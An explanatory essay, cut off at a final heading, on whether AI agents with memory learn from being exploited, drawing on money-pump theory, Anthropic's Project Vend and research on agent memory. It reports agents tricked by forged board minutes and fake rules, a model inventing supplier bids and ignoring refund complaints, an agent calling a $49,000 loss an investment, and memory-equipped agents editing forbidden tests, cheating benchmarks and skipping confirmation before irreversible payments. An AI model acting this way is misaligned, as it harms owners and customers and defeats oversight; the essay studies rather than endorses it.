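# What AI agents with memory or continual learning would learn from being exploited

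## Exploitation, memory and learning after release

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or a firm, for example by buying and selling, answering customers, booking travel or writing code. Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, and researchers are building models that keep changing their own parameters during use. If someone tricks such an agent or drains it of money, it may behave differently afterwards even though its developer has not retrained it. Predicting how it would behave is partly a matter of decision theory, the study of rational choice, and partly a matter of how the agent's memory works.

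A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. In the standard example from decision theory, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. The agent now holds the item it started with and is $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds bring in $300.

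The pump works because the agent's preferences are not coherent. Coherent preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns each outcome a value and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. One axiom, transitivity, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Circular preferences violate this axiom. Another axiom, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

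In a more everyday case, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, let one of them run a small office shop, and staff talked it into giving them discount codes and got some goods for free. Both cases are exploitation, which means using a weakness in how an agent chooses to get it to act in ways that benefit the other party and leave the agent or its owner worse off. The weakness was a circular preference in the trader's case and a readiness to say yes in the shop, which Anthropic suspected came from training the model to be helpful. The owner is the person or firm the agent works for, and usually bears the loss. The counterparty is the other party, whether a user, a customer, a trader or another agent.

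The definition depends on the weakness, because a round trip that costs money is not always a loss. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveller ends up back at the start with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted the trip. A bank statement would look the same if they had been exploited, so an agent that has only its own records may have trouble telling the two cases apart.

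Circular preferences occur in real models. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, notes that language models asked to rank options often put A above B and B above C without putting A above C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise around a single underlying ranking could explain this. If it could, a model that usually picks A over B, and B over C, should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every pairing of model and dataset violated this requirement significantly, and no single ranking with independent noise could account for the violations. A model can fail this test without having a full cycle, so the result establishes that preferences are inconsistent but not how easily a trader could profit from them.

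### Why a fixed model learns nothing lasting

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers adjust them in training and then release the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on why models stop learning at that point, gives the example that praising a model in a chat doesn't change its weights. Cheating the model doesn't change them either. Further training is possible but awkward, because new learning tends to overwrite old learning, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

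Within a single session, the agent may well refuse a fourth payment, because the first three appear in its context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. That text is gone once the session ends. The next morning, the trader takes another $3 from an agent with the same preferences and no memory of the day before. If the agent also lacks memory between sessions, only its developer can fix the problem, by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

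Longer contexts would delay forgetting. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the leading laboratories' bet that a context could one day hold the equivalent of an employee's first six months, so that nobody would need to move that experience into the weights. Such an agent would remember the trader while the context stayed open, but would need another way to keep the experience after that.

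### The direct channel and its carriers

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, wherever the system stores it. The direct channel is a change in an agent's dispositions that comes from its own experience in use, with no decision by its developer to retrain it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents improve over a run of related jobs, supplies a formula that covers the possible forms:

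(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the agent keeps outside them, and e for the experience available at step n, such as tool results, replies or rewards. U is the rule that turns the old state into the new one. For an agent with fixed weights and no memory, U leaves θ and s unchanged, however much the agent lost at that step. The direct channel is open when experience during use changes s, θ or both, and it has three carriers.

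Persistent memory is the most widely used carrier of learning after release. It consists of text or records that are stored outside the weights and that the software around the model loads into later sessions. A note is an entry that the agent writes for itself. The model stays frozen and only the stored material changes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into formation (extracting something worth keeping from what happened), evolution (merging it with older entries, resolving conflicts and discarding what is useless) and retrieval. Memory can have a large effect on ordinary work. *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* (IT之家) reports an Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it on database questions from a continual-learning benchmark, where no one was trying to cheat the agent.

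Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a feature that goes further. "Dreaming" is a scheduled process that reads past sessions and memory stores, looks for recurring mistakes and other patterns, and reorganises the memory between jobs. The firm that builds the agent chooses whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for review. The automatic setting clearly falls within the direct channel. With review switched on, a person decides which lessons to keep, and the process is close to ordinary maintenance.

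An online weight update changes a model's parameters based on data from its use. Many writers count both this and persistent memory as continual learning, meaning learning that continues after release from a stream of new experience. Others, including the Dwarkesh Podcast, use the term only for changes to the weights. The remaining carrier, test-time training, updates some of a model's parameters on the input it is currently processing. The system may discard the adapted parameters at the end of the session and lose the lesson with them, so *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as continual learning only where the system retains the adaptation in later interactions.

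It matters where the lesson is stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model can use what is in its weights without looking anything up, and may generalise from it beyond the original case. But it is then hard to tell how broadly the model will apply the lesson, and a lesson in the weights is much harder to trace or delete than a line in a file.

Changing a model's weights while it is in use is still mostly confined to research. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes the conditions a deployed system would face, with very few training steps and little computing power, as underexplored. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes one candidate, a "sleep" method from Google Research in which the model stops taking input on a schedule and moves what it picked up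 in use into its long-term weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, raising its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That model learned from graded practice problems, not from users, so the experiment is further from the direct channel than the headline might suggest.

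### Three ways to correct incoherence

Some years ago, the debate about coherence in AI raised the related question of what would push an incoherent system towards coherence. Grace answered that the coherence theorems only describe incentives, and something has to respond to them. The agent may reform its own preferences, or its makers or the selection process that produces it may reform it. Coherent rivals may also beat it in competition, as when customers leave an agent that loses $3 a round for one that does not. Only reforming its own preferences requires the agent to learn anything.

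Grace says an agent will reform itself only if there is machinery for noticing the incoherence, caring about it and making changes. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. It now pays $6 for a membership whose morning classes the user cannot attend. If the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and money, but weighs the two inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change by its own standards, though an observer could always say it wanted exactly this sequence. Grace adds in a footnote that makers and users who prefer money to nothing have much the same reason to fix the inconsistency.

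AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose primary author was Grace, divides the condition into four parts. The agent has to be able to detect the flaw, which may lie in the relation among many preferences and be invisible in any one of them. The loss it realistically faces has to be large enough to deserve attention. The agent has to be able to change its preferences. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, which it might not do, because an agent that liked each of the exchanges could equally infer that losing money is good.

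The direct channel may be the mechanism Grace had in mind. An agent that reviews its past sessions might notice the missing $3, and a note or a weight update could then change what it does next. But nothing in this mechanism favours coherence, since a memory file stores whatever is written to it.

The agent that lost three dollars and ended up back at A might record that three swaps returned it to its starting item, and refuse the next such round. That would stop this particular loss, though not every way of breaking the cycle leaves the agent with coherent preferences. It might instead record that traders cheat, and turn away an honest one the following week. This would be defensive suspicion, a learned tendency to treat counterparties as more hostile than the evidence about them supports. Or it might record three good trades with a helpful partner and go back for more, which would make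 it easier to exploit than before. The trader could even plant that entry. This would be memory poisoning, which means getting false facts or harmful instructions into an agent's persistent memory so that they affect later sessions.

The agent might also write nothing to memory, or never read what it wrote, and trade as before. Lasting change depends on so many conditions that it seems sensible to assume none by default. AI Impacts allows that the pressure towards coherence may be so weak that it is often irrelevant, and Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years of this pressure have not made humans coherent.

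### From the loss to the disposition

An agent's notes can turn a loss into a disposition only if the agent notices the loss, records a lesson, recalls it when a similar situation comes up, and applies it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes what has to happen after noticing and recording as four gates: the record survives in storage, reaches the context in which the agent decides, enters the reasoning, and improves the result.

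Most tests of agent learning make failures easy to notice. In one setting of *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent that failed an assignment received a diagnosis and could try once more. Even so, the best system, which ran Claude Opus 5 with frozen weights, passed only 47.7% of the 600 assignments. An agent exploited by a money pump receives no diagnosis, and because each trade goes as it wished, the loss shows only in the total.

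Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) stresses that an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Agents can choose badly. IT之家 reports that when Anthropic had its models play the video game *Pokémon Red*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (the model behind the office shop) wrote 413 memory files and won one badge, while the much newer Claude Fable 5 kept ten files and won four. The newer model is better at most things, so its tidier notes can explain only part of the difference in badges.

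An agent may store a useful lesson and still fail to retrieve it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries before it saw each task. It retrieved the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available. With that recall, an agent that noticed, recorded and applied its lessons perfectly would have acted on them about a quarter of the time. This fits what *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls the weakest-gate hypothesis, that the least reliable step limits the whole process and that improving an earlier step may not help.

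An agent can overlook a note about being exploited even when the note is in its context, or apply it where it does not hold. A model that updates its weights needs fewer steps, because the update itself records the lesson and the model does not have to retrieve it separately. However, the signal that drives the update may not reflect the harm from being exploited, in which case the model would not learn from it.

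Lorica recommends running the agent beside an identical version whose memory is wiped between tasks. The same comparison would show whether being exploited has changed the agent. One copy keeps its record of the pump, the other starts without it, and the trader makes both the same offers. If both copies pay the $3, the experience has not changed the agent's disposition.

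## Whether an exploited agent notices the loss and keeps the lesson

To learn from being exploited, an agent has to notice the loss, record a useful lesson, recall that lesson when it matters, and act on it. If each step has a 50% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that a single loss changes what the agent does next time is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, and a real agent will do better at some steps than at others, but an agent can fail to learn from most of its losses even when it has a reasonable chance of success at every step.

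Being exploited repeatedly helps an agent less than one might expect. The agent needs to notice and record a trick only once, so with the same invented odds, ten losses would give it a 94% chance of having at least one good note. But it has to recall and apply that note each time the trick recurs, and its chance of doing both stays at 25%. The 94% is also too high, because it treats the ten losses as independent, and an agent that misses a trick once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

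### Losses that never reach the agent

An agent that gives away its owner's stock has only a lower balance in its records to show for the loss, if it has that figure at all. A human shopkeeper who did the same would find it harder to pay the rent. The agent's owner could tell it about the loss, but only after noticing it.

An agent's owner can easily fail to notice the loss. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* explains that the agents traded in four parallel channels, two using only Claude Opus and two mixing it with the weaker Claude Haiku. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that people with Opus agents closed about two more deals on average, and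 that Opus got $3.64 more for identical items. The people with weaker agents did not always notice that they were doing worse, though The Decoder says they had no idea.

Exploitation could go unnoticed in the same way as a poor bargain with a better negotiator, though such a bargain isn't necessarily exploitation. Someone who sells one item sees only one price, so even an agent with a perfect memory would have had no loss to record. Only Anthropic could compare the channels and spot the missing $3.64.

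In other cases the agent sees the transaction but lacks the one fact that would reveal the fraud. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has AI agents run vending machines in offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how some customers created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and used it to talk an agent into reselling Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a human still had to approve purchases. The agent could see only users' names, so it could hardly have told the impostor from the employee. If it had reviewed its logs, it would have found what looked like an instruction from a trusted colleague and a sale that followed from it.

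An agent can also have all the figures and still mistake a loss for a gain. Another of Andon Labs' agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" when it sold everything for $1, including $50 store credits. One customer bought a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, but the agent called the deal "an incredible business investment".

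The agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance only after someone asked whether all this was financially viable. By its own estimate the goods would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue. Yet the message opened its list of results with customer loyalty, and described the man with the credits as an investor whose money was keeping the business afloat. The agent went on to cancel the orders, so most of the loss stayed on paper. A note based on that message, however, would have recorded the exploiter as a benefactor. (A customer had also asked the agent to put trust and business scores in every message, and it seemed keener to raise those than to make a profit.)

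Simulations give a cleaner test of whether models recognise scams, because the designers know which suppliers are dishonest. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, and some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, said OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". In one case the model paid a supplier before receiving an order specification. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and in one run spent over $9,000 on an overpriced "membership".

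### Recording the wrong cause

An agent that notices a loss still has to work out which of its actions caused it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* shows how this can go wrong. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email what it took to be wholesalers, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It also had tools for keeping notes on things like cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

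The shop's net worth fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The loss appears in the accounts on the day the shop paid the wholesaler, but Claudius had made its mistake earlier, when it quoted the price.

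An agent that searched its records for the worst day might well conclude that it should stop buying tungsten cubes. The better lesson would be to look up the cost before quoting a price, because the shop later sold some kinds of cube at a profit, after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

An agent can even write down a cause that never existed. On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how it ended. A later session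 that loaded the note would have had little reason to doubt it. Nobody was exploiting Claudius at the time, but an agent that had lost money could explain the loss just as wrongly.

### Agreeing with a lesson and then dropping it

Claudius's best-known failure came after someone else noticed the problem. An employee questioned the wisdom of giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount, saying they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

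By then Claudius could state the lesson, so something must have gone wrong afterwards. It may never have written the decision down, may have written a note and not read it, or may have read the note and still given in to the next person who asked. Anthropic does not say which happened, only that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes". Other incidents suggest that memory was not the whole problem. When a customer pointed out that it was foolish to sell Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, Claudius kept doing so.

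Andon Labs gives stronger evidence that an agent can have a lesson and not apply it. Its agents commonly gave discounts even though it had told them not to. An agent's instructions are normally in its context each time it acts, so these agents had nothing to retrieve. In the company's experience, it helped when an employee or a well-meaning customer reminded the agent of its profit goal and asked it to consider whether its plans were feasible. The agent then doesn't have to recall the goal itself and is under some pressure to act, but someone else must first notice the problem. Andon Labs also asked its agents, in a scheduled daily message, to reflect on their goals and actions. None of them had made a meaningful profit by August 2025.

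Failed recall is easier to see at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs handed to an agent, Luna, in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, because it wanted to see what a Claude model could handle. Luna wrote a staff handbook. According to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, the handbook said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and more after that would bring dismissal. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late, but Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

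*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months without taking any contractual action. Andon Labs finally asked it to search its memory for its rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company admitted that "we had to remind her to act" and said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. If Luna could look it up when told to, the text had probably stayed in storage without reaching the context in which Luna made its decisions.

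Luna at first recommended only a formal warning, even though it had the handbook, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. It agreed to dismissal after a member of staff told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. Under the handbook, a formal warning is right for someone who has not yet had one, so Luna seems to have lost track of what it had already done as well as the rule.

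Nothing in these accounts suggests that the worker set out to profit from Luna's forgetfulness, so this may not count as exploitation. Luna had also written the rule in advance rather than learning it from a loss. But a note about a dishonest customer would presumably depend on the same kind of memory, and there might be nobody to prompt Luna to search for it. Losing money would not force Luna to learn the lesson either. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* reports that the shop's backers will cover rent and running costs for three years, so that the agent can learn without pressure to make a profit. The shop was still losing money in September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

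### What the designers repaired

Claudius's shop, by contrast, recovered. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Someone who saw only the chart might think Claudius had learned from being exploited.

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), points to other causes. Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote the instructions based on the first phase. They gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser for checking prices, and a stock system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Payment links let it collect money before ordering anything. They also told it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products.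 Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic ranks this required check among its most effective changes and says procedures act as a kind of institutional memory.

These repairs left Claudius with much less to learn. With the purchase cost displayed, it no longer had to discover from its falling balance that it was selling below cost. The database tracked customers and orders even if Claudius took no notes. The required check applied the lesson of the metal cubes even if Claudius didn't remember them. People at Anthropic and Andon Labs had noticed the losses, worked out the causes and built fixes into the software. Exploitation therefore changed how the shop behaved through the designers, not through the direct channel.

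One addition worked less well: a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash with the title of CEO, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both give up all of the revenue, while a discount gives up only part of it. Cash rejected over a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started to make money despite its CEO. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

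A rule against discounts can reduce their number without making an agent less eager to please customers, and the agent may then give refunds and credits instead. Because refunds and credits rose in this case, counting only discounts would have overstated how much the agent had learned.

The customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic reports that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Someone else persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new CEO. In the resulting confusion, Claudius announced that a member of staff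 had been elected as the actual CEO, and the people running the project had to take back control.

The fall in discounts therefore partly reflects a fall in requests, and discounts per request would be a fairer measure. Even that measure would not separate the effect of what Claudius had learned from the effects of changes to its model, tools and instructions during the same months. Doing so would have required comparing the phase-two agent with a copy whose memory had been wiped.

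### The Wall Street Journal trial

Anthropic's own staff were losing interest in Claudius, so the company looked for new opponents and lent it to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* for three weeks in late 2025. The reporter Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote an account that To Vima republished. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then the paper let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. After a colleague cited a fake company rule against charging for goods, Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000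 in debt.

After a week Anthropic brought in the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long came back with a document purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also presented forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Cash talked it over with Claudius and gave in, and everything was free again.

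The forged minutes worked much like the fake company rule. In both cases, a customer cited a false authority that Claudius could have checked with Andon Labs but apparently did not. The second version behaved as if it had learned from the first week to end a promotion, but not to verify any document that makes the goods free, which would have been more useful. The agent may not have learned even the narrower lesson itself, since Anthropic had just supplied a better model and a manager to keep it in line.

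Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have broken down because its context filled up with conversations and instructions, which made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. The head of the Anthropic team behind the trial also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones ordinary users get. If the first explanation is right, the haggling did some of the damage, because every exchange with a customer added to the context. That would fit Stern's observation that the defences weakened as the negotiations went on. Being exploited therefore seems to have made the agent more vulnerable during those weeks.

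### Whether newer models keep lessons better

Newer models seem harder to persuade. Axios met a customer at Andon Market who tried and failed to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie and to find out the shop's margins. Luna runs on a later model than any of Claudius's, but reports disagree on which one. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. However, resistance to haggling may come from a model's training or instructions rather than from anything the agent learned by being exploited.

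Vending-Bench 2 comes closer to testing memory, because each run is long enough for an agent to run into trouble early and use the experience later. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the simulated year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

Opus 4.8's poor showing on this test looks partly like a failure of memory. Andon Labs found that the model rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". An agent with two files on the state of its business may update one and later read the other.

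The result surprised Andon Labs, so it reran the test with Opus 4.8 set to reason less before acting. The model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs hypothesizes that long reasoning fills up the context, which the software must then compact, replacing older material with a shorter version that loses detail. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning and went through more than twice as many compactions. If this is the cause, more reasoning can make a model easier to cheat by pushing out its memory of earlier dealings. The rerun doesn't prove this, since less reasoning could have helped in other ways.

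Claude Opus 5 then set a record with a mean final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Models ran competing machines in this version of the test, so the human estimate of $63,000 is not directly comparable. Opus 5 made its money partly by inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Ignoring complaints prevents customers from talking an agent into a refund, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned to tell honest customers from dishonest ones.

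A final balance is also little evidence of how an agent became cautious. A model that distrusts every supplier from the first day could finish the year with about as much money as one that pays one swindler and never pays another, but only the second has learned from exploitation. To tell them apart, a tester would have to compare what each agent pays the first fraudulent supplier it meets with what it pays later ones.

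## How a lesson in a note spreads beyond its occasion

Suppose a customer called Dana uses the discount code SPRING50, which a shop never issued, and the owner tells the shop's agent that this cost $20. The agent writes a note about the loss for later use. The note could be about that code, about Dana or about customers in general, and the agent would treat the next customer differently depending on which it wrote.

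### From an episode to an action

After an episode, a model summarises it, and the software stores the summary and loads it for a later task. The lesson can become broader or narrower when the model writes the summary, and again when the model acts on the summary.

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an early form of this. The model turns a bare result, such as pass or fail, into a short written account of what went wrong, which is added to its context for the next episode. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by 22 percentage points over a strong baseline. The next episode was another attempt at the same task, so there was little chance of misapplying a lesson.

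Later systems carry lessons from one task to another. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this while browsing websites. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. It then writes up to three lessons. After a success, they describe what worked, and after a failure, they describe how to avoid the mistake. For each new task, the software finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.

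On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, this raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks, keeping lessons from failures as well as successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%.

An exploited agent might not get the same benefit, because the same model acts and judges the outcome. On the shopping tasks, its judgments were correct 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that varying this accuracy between 70% and 90% made little difference, but they varied it by flipping judgments at random. Swindlers design their deals to look like successes, so the agent's errors would all be failures judged as successes. The vending agent that called a $49,000 loss an incredible investment would presumably have recorded the deal as a success and noted how to repeat it.

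ReasoningBank also prompts the model for lessons that aren't tied to particular websites or queries. In a variant that compares several attempts at one task, the prompt forbids mentioning specific websites, queries or strings of text. This suits web browsing, where the next task will be on a different page. In the shop, the same rule would stop the agent from writing "SPRING50" and might discourage it from naming Dana, leaving a lesson about codes or customers in general.

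*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model in three roles, to attempt a task, extract lessons from the attempt, and turn those lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into a growing playbook and counts how often each one helped or harmed. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email, the average score rose from 42.4 to 56.1 when the agent learned as it went, and to 59.5 when it had first practised on training tasks.

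AppWorld gives the agent useful signals, such as whether its code ran. When the agent had neither such signals nor the correct answers, its accuracy on a test of labelling financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, although it rose on a second financial test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that misleading signals can pollute the playbook.

Retrieval also affects how widely a lesson applies. Hu and colleagues point out that some systems consult memory only once, at the start of a task. If Dana opens by asking about delivery times and gives a code ten messages later, such a system may have loaded the notes on delivery but not the one on fake codes.

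### The memory trap

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents carry lessons beyond the situations they came from. The scope of a memory is the range of situations in which its lesson is warranted. To locate errors in scope, the paper compares three sets of situations: those in which the history H (what actually happened) warrants the lesson, sc(H); those that the memory m covers as written, sc(m); and those in which the agent π acts on the memory, sc_π(m).

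An agent overgeneralises when writing if its note covers situations that the history does not warrant:

sc(m) ∖ sc(H) ≠ ∅

It overgeneralises when acting if it applies the memory in a situation x that lies outside both the history's scope and the note's own wording:

x ∈ sc_π(m), but x ∉ sc(m) and x ∉ sc(H)

An agent can overgeneralise a lesson when it writes a note or when it acts on one. For example, a user might tell an agent to delete a scratch file without asking first. If the agent writes "do not ask for confirmation", the note is too broad, and following it literally will lead the agent to skip confirmation on a bank transfer. If it writes "do not ask before deleting scratch files" and still skips confirmation on the transfer, it has overgeneralised when acting. A raw transcript only records what happened, so an agent using one can overgeneralise only when it acts.

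Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In each experiment, an agent went through a harmless scripted session and wrote a note about it. A fresh session then began with that note, the raw transcript, or no memory, and the agent faced a task outside the lesson's scope.

The main experiment used 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. In 300 later simulated scenarios, the agent needed to ask the user or run a check before doing something irreversible. A model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later scenarios at 9.

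Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of episodes. With its own notes, it skipped the check in 66% to 81%, depending on the type of scenario. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from under 1% to between 35% and 58%. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.6 had noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With that note, it sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts, compared with none of ten without it. The notes came only from coding chores but were about as harmful in everyday matters such as housing and education.

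Of 599 permission notes, 93% were rated broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. The scale runs from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The notes' wording explains only part of the increase in unsafe actions. Agents with notes in the lower three levels still acted unsafely in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 phrased only 15% of its permission notes as standing rules, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still increased unsafe actions in every comparison.

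In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests over ten sessions, where changing the test was the right fix, and then met tests they should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.8 at first remarked that a new task had nothing to do with the small project in its notes. After a failed submission, it decided that the task matched the pattern in its notes exactly, and edited a test it had been told not to modify. On ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that can be passed only by cheating, it cheated 29% of the time without memory and 74% of the time with notes.

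The experiment closest to exploitation used messages from people hurt by lenient feedback. One had failed an exam after nobody marked down their vague work, and another had submitted a report that someone approved without checking. Agents wrote notes about these users and later reviewed 40 sound arguments. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of them without memory and about 60% with its notes. The users had asked for strictness, so a harsher tone would be fair, but inventing flaws doesn't help anyone who wants accurate criticism.

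Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. So a note can make an agent too harsh or too indulgent, depending on the episode it came from.

### From harmless sessions to exploitation

No one cheated the agents in these experiments, so applying the results to exploitation is an inference. It has some support because an exploited agent would write its note with the same tool and read it in the same way. Like a note about being exploited, the notes about lenient feedback came from stories of harm, and they made agents find fault where there was none. Dana's fake code could similarly make an agent doubt genuine codes.

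The main experiment's results may not fully carry over to agents that learn from being exploited. In the experiment, the user gave the agent an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. An agent might draw a weaker lesson from a loss, or none. The instruction also led agents to drop a check, whereas a loss would more naturally lead them to add one. An unnecessary check usually does less harm than a missing one, though turning away honest customers is expensive too.

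The percentages also don't show how often this would happen in a real shop. Liang and colleagues chose later tasks where the lesson did not apply, and they loaded each note automatically. A shop agent would meet many customers to whom its lesson did apply, and it might often fail to retrieve the note. The models differed widely. In scenarios that called for asking the user, Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, acted unsafely in about 5% of episodes with notes, compared with about 80% for Sonnet 4.6.

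The same design could test exploitation directly. A customer would cheat the agent in the first session, an honest customer would come in the next, and the tester would count how often the agent refused the honest customer with and without the note.

### One fake code and four rules

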